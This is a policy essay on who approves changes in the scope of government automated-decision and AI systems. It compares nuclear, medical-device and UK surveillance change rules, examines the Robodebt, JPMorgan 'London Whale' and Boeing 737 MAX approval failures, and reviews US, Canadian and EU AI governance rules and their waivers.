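The hypothetical agency could apply the same method by publishing a list of purposes for its model. At first, the only entry would be "ranking housing-benefit claims for document checks". The minister would need an outside commissioner's agreement to add "suspending payments". Proposal (a) would do more than add a purpose because it needs disability records, so the agency would have to seek a completely new approval. The list works only if its wording is narrow, as with a vendor's stated purpose under the EU's AI Act. An entry such as "reducing fraud and error in benefits" could cover both proposals.

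### Why widening and narrowing differ

The principle is clearest in the surveillance law, but both US systems contain versions of it. The nuclear criteria mostly concern increases in risk, and an operator can adjust part of an approved method of analysis without an amendment if the results are more cautious or essentially the same. For the highest-risk medical devices, a separate FDA rule lets manufacturers strengthen a warning or delete an unsupported use before the FDA approves the change.

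There are good reasons for this difference. If an agency widens a system by mistake, people who were previously outside it may lose money or privacy, whereas an agency that narrows a system by mistake usually loses some savings and can switch the old use back on. Stopping a harmful use also has to be quick, so an official who discovers that the model is suspending the wrong people should not have to find three approvers first.

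But it can be hard to tell which changes count as narrowing. The nuclear regulation counts a removal as a change because taking out a backup pump can be dangerous, whereas the surveillance law treats removing a purpose as minor. In the benefit model, removing the suspension function would protect claimants, but removing the random control group, the audit log or the search for underpayments would make mistakes harder to find or leave people without money they are owed. The lighter procedure should therefore apply only to changes that reduce what the agency can do to people and leave the safeguards in place.

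A cautious manager may also keep a doubtful use running if one signature can end it but restoring it takes six months. Britain's duty to remove unnecessary purposes partly addresses this, but it depends on an official admitting that a purpose is unnecessary. An agency could also let a named official halt a use for up to 30 days. Within that period, the official could restart exactly the same use with a written explanation. Restarting it later or in a different form would require full approval.

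### Who classifies, who checks and what happens in an emergency

| | US nuclear plants | US medical software | UK bulk warrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who classifies a change | The operator | The developer, against a plan that FDA has authorised | Mostly Parliament, through the definitions in the Act |
| Who approves a widening | The NRC | FDA | The minister and a Judicial Commissioner |
| Who checks the classification | The NRC, from reports and inspections | FDA, mainly through inspections | The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, through inspections |
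| What happens in an emergency | A senior operator may depart from the licence to protect the public | The plan offers no special route | The minister may add a purpose first and seek approval afterwards |

The nuclear method gives the most discretion to the party that wants the change. The people who run a plant know it best, and asking the NRC about every small change would be impractical. But they also have a reason to avoid delay, and Boeing's own description of a change to the 737 MAX affected how closely the aviation regulator examined it. The British method makes it harder to classify a change as minor for convenience, because adding a purpose is a major modification even if the minister thinks it trivial. Someone must still judge whether new wording varies a purpose or only clarifies it.

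Spot checks alone may not reveal wrong classifications. Suppose four of the 360 changes that the hypothetical agency did not send to reviewers should have been sent. An auditor who examines 36 of the 360 at random has about a 34% chance of picking at least one of the four (1 − 0.9⁴). Examining half would raise the chance to about 94% but take five times as long. If the agency logs a reason for every change, the auditor can instead start with the entries that mention new users, new records or payments.

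Emergency rules differ in what they allow. eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* allows a nuclear plant operator to depart from the licence in an emergency if the public needs immediate protection and no adequate action within the licence is apparent. At a minimum, a licensed senior operator must approve the action first. An operator could not use this power to bring forward a profitable upgrade.

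The British urgent procedure can be used to widen surveillance. A major modification that the minister considers urgent takes effect without a commissioner's approval. An official may sign for a minister who cannot reasonably sign in time, provided the minister has expressly authorised the change. Under section 147 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the minister must inform a Judicial Commissioner, who has until the end of the third working day after the change to decide. If the commissioner refuses, the warrant continues as if unmodified, and the service must stop the new activity as soon as it reasonably can, but what it did before then remains lawful. The Act contains a parallel procedure for warrants to acquire communications data in bulk.

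A benefits agency might face a real emergency, such as a criminal gang submitting thousands of false claims overnight, and waiting months for a review could then be very expensive. But an urgent procedure copied directly from the surveillance law would be too generous for proposal (b). If the agency suspended payments on a Thursday, the commissioner could take until the following Tuesday to decide, and a claimant due money on Friday might already have missed the rent. If the commissioner refused approval, further suspensions would stop, but nobody would be compensated.

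The agency could limit the damage by allowing an urgent change only for claims that specific evidence links to the attack, such as a shared bank account. It should tell the commissioner the same day, and payments should restart automatically if no decision arrives in time. If the commissioner refuses, the agency should pay the arrears and any costs that the suspension caused. DWP's suspensions of Universal Credit claims during the pandemic show how large an emergency measure can become without such limits.

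### Measured limits and disputed purposes

Nuclear engineers can measure pressure and temperature and calculate the radiation dose from an accident. They can disagree about a calculation, but almost everyone agrees that damage to a reactor core is bad. Medical software is often similar, because doctors can usually establish later whether a patient had a stroke, and both the patient and the manufacturer want the program to detect strokes.

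Officials can measure parts of the benefit model just as well. A random sample shows how many flags are right, whatever anyone thinks of the policy. But people can accept every measurement and still disagree about proposal (b). In the earlier example, suspending a payment immediately saves an extra £300 when the flag is right and costs the claimant £1,000 when it is wrong. Suspension is worthwhile only if the share of right flags is above h / (h + 300), where h is the harm from a wrong suspension in pounds.

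For housing benefit, 47% of flags are right. An official who puts the harm of a wrong flag at £1,000 needs 77% to be right and will reject the proposal. Another, who thinks most people can borrow from relatives and puts the harm at £200, needs only 40% and will accept it. Checking more claims won't settle their disagreement. Better evidence about debts and evictions would narrow it, but they might still differ on how much a month of fear matters, or on whether the state may ever take that risk with someone who has done nothing wrong.

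Nuclear rules also depend on a value judgment about how much risk to the public is acceptable. The NRC made that judgment in advance through its safety goals, and the risk measures in its 2026 proposal are based on them. An agency could similarly ask its minister or legislature to decide how much harm from wrongly suspending benefits is tolerable before anyone proposes a change. Managers would then find it harder to choose a limit that justified their plan. That decision might not last, though, because a new government can change a benefit's purpose, while a reactor's safety limits don't depend on elections in the same way.

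Claimants respond to the system in ways that a pump does not, such as by giving up when their payments stop. Agencies also rarely start with anything as thorough as a plant's safety report, so they would have to write down what the model does and what harm it can cause before they could apply any criteria to changes.

The surveillance law is the closest of the three to the problem in proposal (b), because it deals directly with purposes instead of relying on a test to settle them. Its commissioner protects people against unlawful or unreasonable decisions, and is harder for a minister to pressure than an official in the same department. But a commissioner who applied the same standard to benefits might well conclude that a reasonable minister could put the harm at £200. The minister should therefore have to publish that figure with the proposal, so that claimants and legislators can challenge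 it before the payments stop. Publication is possible for a housing benefit, though secrecy would often prevent it in intelligence work.

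## Three approvals that failed: Robodebt, JPMorgan and the Boeing 737 MAX

Australia's Robodebt scheme, a trading-risk model at JPMorgan and the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX all passed through formal approval before they did great harm. In each case, people expanded what the system did or what others relied on it for. Lawyers, risk managers or safety engineers were responsible for checking such changes, and some had doubts. Official inquiries later established much of what these reviewers knew, what they signed and what others kept from them.

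### Robodebt: an average becomes a debt

Australia pays many benefits fortnightly and reduces each payment according to what the person earned that fortnight. The tax office usually had only the total an employer had paid someone over a longer period, often a year. Robodebt's software divided that total evenly across the fortnights. Where the average was higher than the earnings a person had declared, it calculated an overpayment. The software used fixed rules chosen by officials, not machine learning.

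Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and correctly claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights. The year's earnings are $13,000, an average of $500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, the software calculates an overpayment of $200 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefit. It raises a debt of $2,600 against someone who owes nothing, and a 10% penalty could add another $260.

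A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in 2023. Its overview, in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how officials used tax records before the scheme. They compared the records with people's declarations and chose about 20,000 files a year for an officer to investigate. The officer contacted the person and, if necessary, the employer. Officers used averages only in limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement.

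| Element of scope | Before | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | About 20,000 high-risk files a year | 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years |
| Data used | Tax records as a prompt, then details from people and employers | Tax records, unless the person disproved them |
| Quantity predicted | Actual earnings in each fortnight, where officers could find them | Average earnings per fortnight |
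| Decision informed | Which files an officer investigated | Whether somebody owed money, and how much |
| Bodies using it | Department of Human Services | Unchanged |

### Lawyers who never heard the question

Two departments shared responsibility for Robodebt. Human Services paid the benefits and devised the scheme, while Social Services was in charge of benefit policy and law. Social Services was therefore a potential approver, with its own lawyers and a different job.

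That approver spotted the problem early. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, sets out the correspondence. On 7 November 2014 a policy official at Social Services wrote that averaging "does not accord with legislation" and that he couldn't see how officials could defend the resulting debts in court. The department's formal legal advice followed on 18 December in a single sentence, which said that such a debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework".

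Human Services had lawyers too, but its staff asked them about other things. In January 2015 the lawyers advised on whether the department could make people respond online and what it could do if they failed to. On 22 January an assistant director drafted another question about whether anything prevented the department from applying averaged income to people's records. Her director told her to hold the question back, saying they were "very safe based on the policy advice we have to date".

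The director may well have believed this. Staff in the branch had read one section of the Social Security Act as permitting averages, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission later blamed the branch's "profound ignorance" of the law. At this stage the scheme looks like an honest mistake that an email to a lawyer could have corrected.

### How the warning disappeared

On 20 January, Social Services told Human Services in writing that the method was inconsistent with the law. Over the following weeks officials rewrote the proposal several times.

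| Date in 2015 | Document | What it said about averaging | What it said about new legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January | Draft brief for ministers | The assessment would use "an income smoothing methodology" | Possibly needed |
| 22 January | Revised description of the scheme | Nothing | Nothing |
| 12 February | Final brief | Nothing explicit | Needed, according to Social Services |
| 25 March | Proposal that a Cabinet committee approved | The scheme "will not change how income is assessed" | Not needed |

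Scott Morrison, the minister for social services, signed the February brief on the 20th, agreeing that officials should develop the scheme and keep working on the changes to policy and law. A week later Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told two Social Services officials that the revised scheme would not use averages to calculate debts. Staff then deleted a sentence about spreading income evenly, replaced it with the assurance that nothing would change, and ticked the box for "no legislation". The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell had intentionally misled the two officials, and that this was serious corrupt conduct.

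Some people at Social Services remained uneasy. On 4 March one of its lawyers advised that at least part of the wider package would need legislation. An official asked Human Services to include this warning in the proposal, and a manager there acknowledged the message, but nobody added it. Serena Wilson, the deputy secretary responsible at Social Services, had not seen the lawyer's advice. She read the assurance and concluded that Human Services had given up averaging.

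The Australian Government Solicitor, the government's own legal practice, also checked the proposal and advised that no legislation was necessary to authorise the spending. Whether the department could lawfully raise the debts was a separate question, but a hurried reader could easily mistake the advice for an answer to it.

The head of Social Services signed the proposal, one of 51 in that year's social services budget. Ministers on the Cabinet committee met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks, and worked mainly from the finance department's summaries. None of the ministers read that the scheme depended on averages.

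A simple calculation would have raised suspicion that the proposal still relied on averaging. It still included 866,857 reviews and savings of $1.1 billion, compared with $1.2 billion in the February brief. At 20,000 files a year, the old method would have taken more than 43 years. New software might have made officers faster, but was unlikely to make them ten times faster. The Royal Commission thought that nobody closely involved could have believed the proposal had dropped averaging.

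The Royal Commission faulted Morrison for not asking why the need for legislation had vanished within weeks, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that he could reasonably rely on his department. It reasoned that if he had asked, he would probably have heard that Social Services now had a better understanding of how the scheme complied with the law. That seems right, so even a minister who asked might have received a false answer from officials who believed it.

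### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The full online system started in September 2016, and the department was soon sending 20,000 notices a week. Its pilots had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, so it could have predicted that it would decide most cases using averages. By 27 January 2017 it had used averages to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online scheme. Newspapers ran many stories about people whose debts were demonstrably wrong, some of whom had first heard of their debts from a debt collector.

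That month the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry. Social Services obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who approved averaging "as a last resort" without citing any statute or case. According to the overview in Tasmanian Times, the department gave the Ombudsman this opinion but not the 2014 advice.

When the Ombudsman's office pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over but falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the scheme to let people correct the tax figures. The plan had always included this. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman or tried to, which it also classed as serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four people, including Morrison, of corruption. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because the admissible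 evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

The Ombudsman's office also had doubts that it did not pursue. The Canberra Times' *Department misled independent watchdog on robodebt* reports that a senior investigator, Louise Macleod, could not persuade the acting Ombudsman to include her team's concerns about averaging. The newspaper's *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* reports that the acting Ombudsman did not seek outside legal advice, which the Royal Commission called a failure to "confront a fundamental issue". His April 2017 report concluded that the system's rules accurately reflected the law.

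Ministers then cited the report as proof that Robodebt was lawful. The outside audit made the scheme harder to stop, because the auditor had relied on the departments it was auditing to answer the most important question.

### Courts, refunds and new rules

Later warnings had little effect until they reached a court. Members of the appeals tribunal set aside some debts because an average could not prove what a person had earned in a fortnight. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, and Human Services dealt with the individual cases but otherwise ignored the rulings. In August 2018 an outside law firm advised in draft that the method was unlawful, but the departments never obtained a final version or acted on the draft.

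In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that averages alone could not establish a debt. The Federal Court declared the same that November, more than four and a half years after ministers approved the scheme. The government repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly $2,000 each, and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a wider count of more than 500,000 victims.

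The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations. Several deal directly with the approval in 2015:

- Every new policy proposal should state whether it needs legislation to be lawful, separately from any legislation to authorise spending.
- Departments should attach any legal advice on that point to the versions that ministers and other agencies receive.
- The proposal should state whether the Australian Government Solicitor has reviewed and agreed with the advice.
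- Department heads and public servants should have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations.

By February 2026 the government had told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that it had implemented all four. As worded, the second and third leave a gap, because a department that never asks its lawyers for advice has none to attach. In 2015 a director at Human Services stopped the question before it reached a lawyer. The National Anti-Corruption Commission describes a stricter rule that would close this gap by requiring an independent legal adviser to confirm in writing that a measure is lawful before it goes to ministers.

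The Royal Commission also asked the government to consider a general legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a framework in late 2024. Amendments to the Privacy Act passed that year require organisations and federal agencies, from 10 December 2026, to describe in their privacy policies how they use computer programs in decisions that significantly affect people. This should help claimants find out that a program was involved, but it would not have revealed to Robodebt's claimants that the program's method was unlawful.

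### JPMorgan: a new measure of risk

JPMorgan's chief investment office invested money that the bank did not need for lending. By early 2012 its traders held a huge portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The bank controlled risk partly by limiting value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the most a portfolio could lose in a day, except on its worst few days. The office exceeded its VaR limit in January 2012, and at the end of that month the bank approved a new VaR model for it.

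The new model cut the calculated risk by 50% overnight, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the investigation into the losses. The model determined how much the traders could trade, though it made no trades itself. Suppose the limit is $100 million and the old model calculates the risk at $130 million, so the traders have to sell. If the new model calculates $65 million for the same positions, they can increase them by half and stay within the limit.

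An internal group separate from the traders had reviewed the model and noticed a serious weakness. According to the business magazine CFO, the group found that staff calculated VaR on spreadsheets in a way that was "error prone". The model was approved anyway, and the bank never upgraded its systems to automate the calculation. The bank's own report on the affair, quoted by Henrico Dolfing (2024), describes staff copying and pasting figures from one spreadsheet to another.

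One formula also contained an error that lowered the reported risk, as Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) explains. The spreadsheet was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but according to the website Forensic Legibility, it divided by their sum, which made every movement look half as large as it was. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct result is 10/105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gives 10/210, or 4.8%. The new model also used a different method from the old one, so the error may not account for the whole fall in reported risk.

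The bank's internal task force found evidence that the reviewers had hurried because the investment office wanted relief from its limit, and that they had accepted little testing against past results. Their approval depended on a plan to fix the spreadsheets, but the office did not complete the plan and nobody made it stop using the model.

People inside the investment office were poorly placed to object, so it lacked what bank regulators call effective challenge. CFO reports that some of the office's risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge its practices, and that its new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built their positions. A different risk measure indicated that losses could reach $6.3 billion, but a risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage".

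The portfolio lost more than $6.2 billion that year. By April 2013 the bank was using at least its fourth model for the portfolio since January 2012, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013). Regulators fined the bank about $1 billion.

Forensic Legibility argues that the bank's main mistake was to let the office propose a change to the measure that constrained it. But the people who use a model often know best when it needs replacing, and a ban on such proposals could keep bad models in use. A better rule would require the old and new models to run side by side for several months, with the old limit in force until reviewers can explain the difference in results. The hypothetical benefits agency would need the same rule if managers who had exceeded a ceiling on wrong flags proposed a new way of counting them.

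### Boeing: more authority for MCAS

Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo. The MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose back down.

In the original design, MCAS acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, when two different kinds of measurement both met the conditions for activating it. It could move the tail by about 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and dropped one of the two measurements. A single faulty sensor could then trigger a movement about four times as large, and MCAS could repeat it.

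As with proposal (b), automatic suspension, the same mistake would now have much worse consequences. But Boeing kept its earlier hazard rating and did not send a revised safety assessment to the key engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft.

The US transportation department's inspector general found in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. In March 2016 a Boeing pilot asked the training officials to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them in 2022.

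Boeing also relied on a doubtful assumption about pilots. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that Boeing expected crews who had never heard of MCAS to cope with a malfunction. The company's safety analysis allowed them about four seconds to react. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic.

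Many of the people who checked the aircraft for the FAA worked for Boeing. The regulator has too few specialists to examine every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to act on its behalf. These employees know the design well, but the manufacturer pays and promotes them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. Some Boeing staff raised concerns about MCAS, but the company dismissed those concerns or handled them inadequately, according to AirInsight (2020).

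The FAA certified the first model of the MAX on 8 March 2017, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight, which crashed in Indonesia. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Regulators grounded the MAX after an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people, according to Insurance Journal's *House Report Slams FAA, Boeing for ‘Horrific Culmination’ of Failures* (2020).

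The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). Democrats wrote the report, but the inspector general's account of who knew about MCAS is consistent with its findings.

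The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing redesigned MCAS. The new version compares two sensors, acts only once each time they detect a problem, and leaves pilots enough control to overcome it. A month later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems that can act without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each employee who acts on the agency's behalf. It may not delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond.

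### What another signature would have changed

| Cause | Robodebt | JPMorgan | Boeing | Would another signature have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld information | Ministers did not read about averaging | Little sign of it in the review | Key FAA engineers did not know that MCAS had changed | Only if the signer gathered separate evidence |
| Pressure of time | Officials had days to draft the proposal | The office was over its limit | Airbus had a rival aircraft | Only if the signer could postpone the decision |
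| Reviewers who depended on the proposer | Social Services relied on Human Services to describe the scheme | Some risk managers felt unable to object | Boeing employees acted for the FAA | Yes, if the signer came from outside |
| No follow-up | Work on new legislation lapsed | Nobody automated the spreadsheets | The FAA's engineers received no revised assessment | No |

Several officials signed off on Robodebt, and a sixth or seventh who read the same assurance would probably have made the same mistake. An independent lawyer would have been a better check, but only if asked the right question and given the right facts. If Human Services had said that the scheme "will not change how income is assessed", the lawyer might have approved it too. The lawyer would have needed to see the software's rules, or a sample debt with the calculation behind it.

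The National Anti-Corruption Commission thinks competent independent legal advice would very likely have stopped Robodebt in its 2015 form. This judgment benefits from hindsight, but it is strong because the lawyers who considered averaging before the scheme began doubted it, and the Solicitor-General later rejected it. The case for an extra approver at JPMorgan is weaker because the reviewers already knew the spreadsheets were unreliable, and an outsider might have accepted the same promise to fix them.

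Haste is harder to fix by adding approvers, because each one needs time that the proposer does not want to give. In 2015 Human Services had less than a week to turn the minister's approval into a costed proposal, and another approver would probably have skimmed it. An approver with the power to defer the scheme to the next year's budget could have waited for legal advice, at the cost of a year's expected savings.

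Outside approval is most valuable where reviewers depend on the proposer. An FAA engineer with no career at Boeing could have insisted on a new assessment of MCAS, but only if someone had told them about the 2.5-degree limit. Reviewers need information as well as independence. The Ombudsman was independent of both Australian departments but still repeated their account.

Signing an approval cannot ensure that people later keep their promises. Morrison approved further work on legislation, and JPMorgan's reviewers expected the bank to fix the spreadsheets, but both systems went ahead without these steps. An expiry date would have put the burden on the people who wanted to continue. If approval of JPMorgan's new model had expired after 60 days unless a reviewer had seen the automated version working, the office would have returned to the old model and its old limit by the end of March 2012.

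## What the rules for government AI require, and who can waive them

If an American agency copied Robodebt today, the federal government's AI rules would not apply, because the scheme's software applied a formula that officials had written. Canada's rules would cover such a scheme. For systems that count as AI, the United States requires one reviewer and one signature. Canada requires more reviewers and more senior approval as the possible harm grows, while the European Union mostly has providers assess their own systems. US agencies can also exempt a tool from review by reclassifying it, as three departments and agencies did in 2026 with tools they had earlier rated as high-impact.

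### One reviewer and one signature in the United States

OMB's 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, sets minimum practices for high-impact AI. It presumes that AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for detecting benefit fraud or deciding whether someone stays eligible for a benefit. An American version of the housing model would probably qualify, especially under proposal (b), automatic suspension. Before launch, OMB requires an agency to do roughly the following:

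1. Test the system in a way that reflects real use, and plan how to reduce its risks.
2. Write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights.
3. Have someone in the agency who took no part in development review the assessment for concerns or gaps.
4. Give the reviewer's comments to the official who will decide whether to accept the risk.
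5. Obtain that official's signature.

The reviewer must be independent of the system's development but could still work for the programme office and share its savings target. The reviewer examines the assessment and is not required to test the model. The official who signs must receive the reviewer's comments but does not have to answer them.

OMB tells agencies to let officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept risk, and encourages agencies to choose officials who are responsible for the results of the programme using the AI. In the hypothetical agency, that official could be the manager who proposed automatic suspension.

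The memorandum justifies this mainly by the need for speed. OMB argues that AI can improve services and reduce costs, that bureaucratic bottlenecks delay these benefits, and that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk. It also links faster adoption to American competitiveness. Having a lower-level official sign has other advantages. The official who runs the benefit checks knows more about claimants than a deputy secretary with 40 forms to sign, and a single signature makes clear who is responsible. These are good reasons to let a manager reorder document checks, but much weaker reasons to let a manager suspend payments, because the manager also wants the savings.

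Multi-party approval needs at least two parties who can each refuse, and the minimum practices provide only one. Other federal rules fill part of the gap. Each large agency must have an AI governance board that is chaired by its deputy secretary or an equivalent and includes legal, privacy and civil-rights officials. The board could approve individual uses, but the memorandum doesn't require it to. A senior official must also give federal IT systems a separate security authorisation, but this covers whether a system is safe to run, not whether it should stop someone's rent assistance. An agency can add its own second approver, since OMB encourages extra practices, but OMB also tells agencies to remove unnecessary requirements.

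The memorandum is vague about whether a change of scope restarts the process. The impact assessment must describe how the agency will reassess a system after a significant modification, but the agency writes those terms itself. The independent review and the signature are part of the assessment, so a full update should repeat them, though OMB doesn't say so. OMB also asks agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. Managers could cite this to support proposal (a), the extension to disability benefit, even though only 7.5% of the disability flags would be correct.

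Claimants probably could not sue an agency for skipping a review, since the memorandum states that it creates no rights for the public. Enforcement depends on officials inside the government, mainly OMB and the agency's own Chief AI Officer and inspector general.

### Canada's levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* ties review and approval to a system's impact. Canada has amended the directive since April 2024, so some details may have changed. The text in force at that time set these requirements:

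| Level | Typical effect of a decision | Peer review before launch | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | None | None |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | At least one expert | None |
| III | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | At least one expert | The deputy head, the department's most senior civil servant |
| IV | Very high, irreversible | At least two experts | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

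Level IV comes close to multi-party approval. The department must want the system, two experts must report on it, and ministers from outside the department must agree. But those ministers belong to the same government, so the rule can restrain a department but not a cabinet that wants the change. At Level III, the deputy head has authority over both the people who run the programme and the people who criticise it. At Levels I and II, the directive lets the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme go ahead without anyone else's approval.

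Much therefore depends on the level, which the department determines by completing its own impact assessment. A system rated moderate, as Canada's immigration department rated its visitor-visa triage, needs no approval from the deputy head, however many people it covers. At the higher levels, a human must also make the final decision. If the hypothetical agency admitted that a suspension could lead to eviction, the directive might rule out proposal (b), so managers would have a strong reason to describe the harm as short-term.

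Canada's text is clearer than OMB's about changes to a system. The assistant deputy minister must update the impact assessment when the system's functionality or scope changes, and if the new assessment results in a higher level, the requirements for that level apply. It is less clear whether a department must commission a new peer review when the level stays the same.

The directive also reserves the government's right to test proprietary software and to let outsiders audit it. A department that keeps this right in its contract can find out what a vendor changed without relying on the vendor's account.

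### The European Union: a clear restart, but mostly self-assessment

The EU's AI Act has the firmest rule on changes, requiring a new conformity assessment for a substantial modification. For most listed uses, including decisions about public benefits, the provider conducts that assessment itself and no authority has to approve the result, though some biometric systems need an outside assessor. A public body must also send a national regulator its assessment of the effects on people's rights, but it doesn't have to wait for permission.

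The Act does require two people to agree in one situation, which is remote biometric identification (for example, searching a crowd for faces on a watch list). Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

The word "separately" is important. Suppose a system produces 100 wrong matches and each officer accepts 20% of them. Four wrong matches get through if the two officers judge independently, but 20 do if the second officer trusts the first. In the experiment with two-person crews, the crews made as many automation errors as individuals, which suggests that real pairs may be far from independent.

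The rule applies to individual outputs and would not stop an agency from extending a system to new purposes. EU or national law can also waive it where it would be disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, the fields where governments are most likely to use such systems.

None of these duties applies yet, since the postponement of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 also covers the two-person check.

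### Pilots, security systems, reclassification and waivers

An American agency that doesn't want to follow OMB's minimum practices has several lawful ways to avoid them:

| Exception | Who decides | Written reasons | Public notice | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Chief AI Officer | Not required | Not required for the exemption | "Limited" duration, with no maximum |
| Finding that a listed use is not high-impact | An agency official, who notifies the Chief AI Officer | Required | Summary | None |
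| Waiver | Chief AI Officer | Required, with a risk assessment | Summary | None, but the officer must confirm it every year |
| National security system | Nobody, because the memorandum doesn't apply | Depends on other policies | Depends on other policies | None |

A pilot must be limited in scale and duration. People must be able to opt out when possible, and the agency should still follow the minimum practices where practicable. These conditions are loose enough to cover a system that has been running for some time. The trade publication FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), moved a licence-plate analysis tool back to "pilot" status in July, although the tool had become operational in September 2025. ICE gave no reason for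 the change and deleted the safeguard information from the tool's inventory entry.

The EU is stricter about trials in real conditions. Article 60 of the AI Act limits them to six months, with one possible extension of up to six more, and requires that people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A pilot of proposal (b) would have difficulty meeting that last condition, since nobody can fully reverse an eviction.

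National security systems follow separate policies, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices even for AI outside those systems. At the Defense Department, which reported 378 AI uses in February 2026, a central office writes the policy on responsible AI while the military services and other components carry it out, according to GAO. The department's January 2026 strategy prioritized speed, and GAO found that the central office had collaboration and staffing problems. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, describes similar presidential pressure on the security agencies. Secrecy can justify withholding a system's details from the public, but not leaving out a second approver. British bulk warrants are also secret, but a Judicial Commissioner still has to approve a new purpose.

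A finding that a system is not high-impact usually depends on whether its output is a "principal basis" for a decision. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) argues that DHS avoids the high-impact label by pointing out that a human reviews the output, and calls this defence a fallacy. Froude works for Democracy Forward, a legal group that often opposes the administration, but wrote in a personal capacity. Under OMB's text, AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, which supports part of the argument.

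Human review can still make a difference, for example when staff never see the score. An approver could test a claim that it does by checking whether staff correct deliberately wrong outputs. If staff accept most of them, the output is in effect the basis for the decision, regardless of how the inventory classifies it.

One office can also influence classification across the government. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, advised that AI that supports applicant evaluation or quality control before a job offer is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). But OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes pre-employment screening and hiring. The advice seems reasonable for software that looks for missing documents, but harder to defend for software that helps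 decide which applicants a manager considers.

Waivers have the strictest conditions of the three exceptions that agencies decide for themselves. To grant one, the Chief AI Officer must find in writing that meeting a requirement would increase overall risks or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days, and must reassess the waiver if the conditions or context of use change significantly. The main weakness is that the decision is left to one person whose job includes promoting AI.

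### The Homeland Security directive

A revised DHS directive on AI, which took effect in September 2026, gave the department's Chief AI Officer a much wider power to waive rules. According to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026), the officer can waive any requirement in the directive, including its prohibitions. One of these bars the department from using AI to improperly monitor or track people on a large scale. CDO Magazine reports that the January 2025 version also banned improper profiling and targeting people in retaliation for exercising their constitutional rights. FedScoop describes the new directive as mostly in line with that version.

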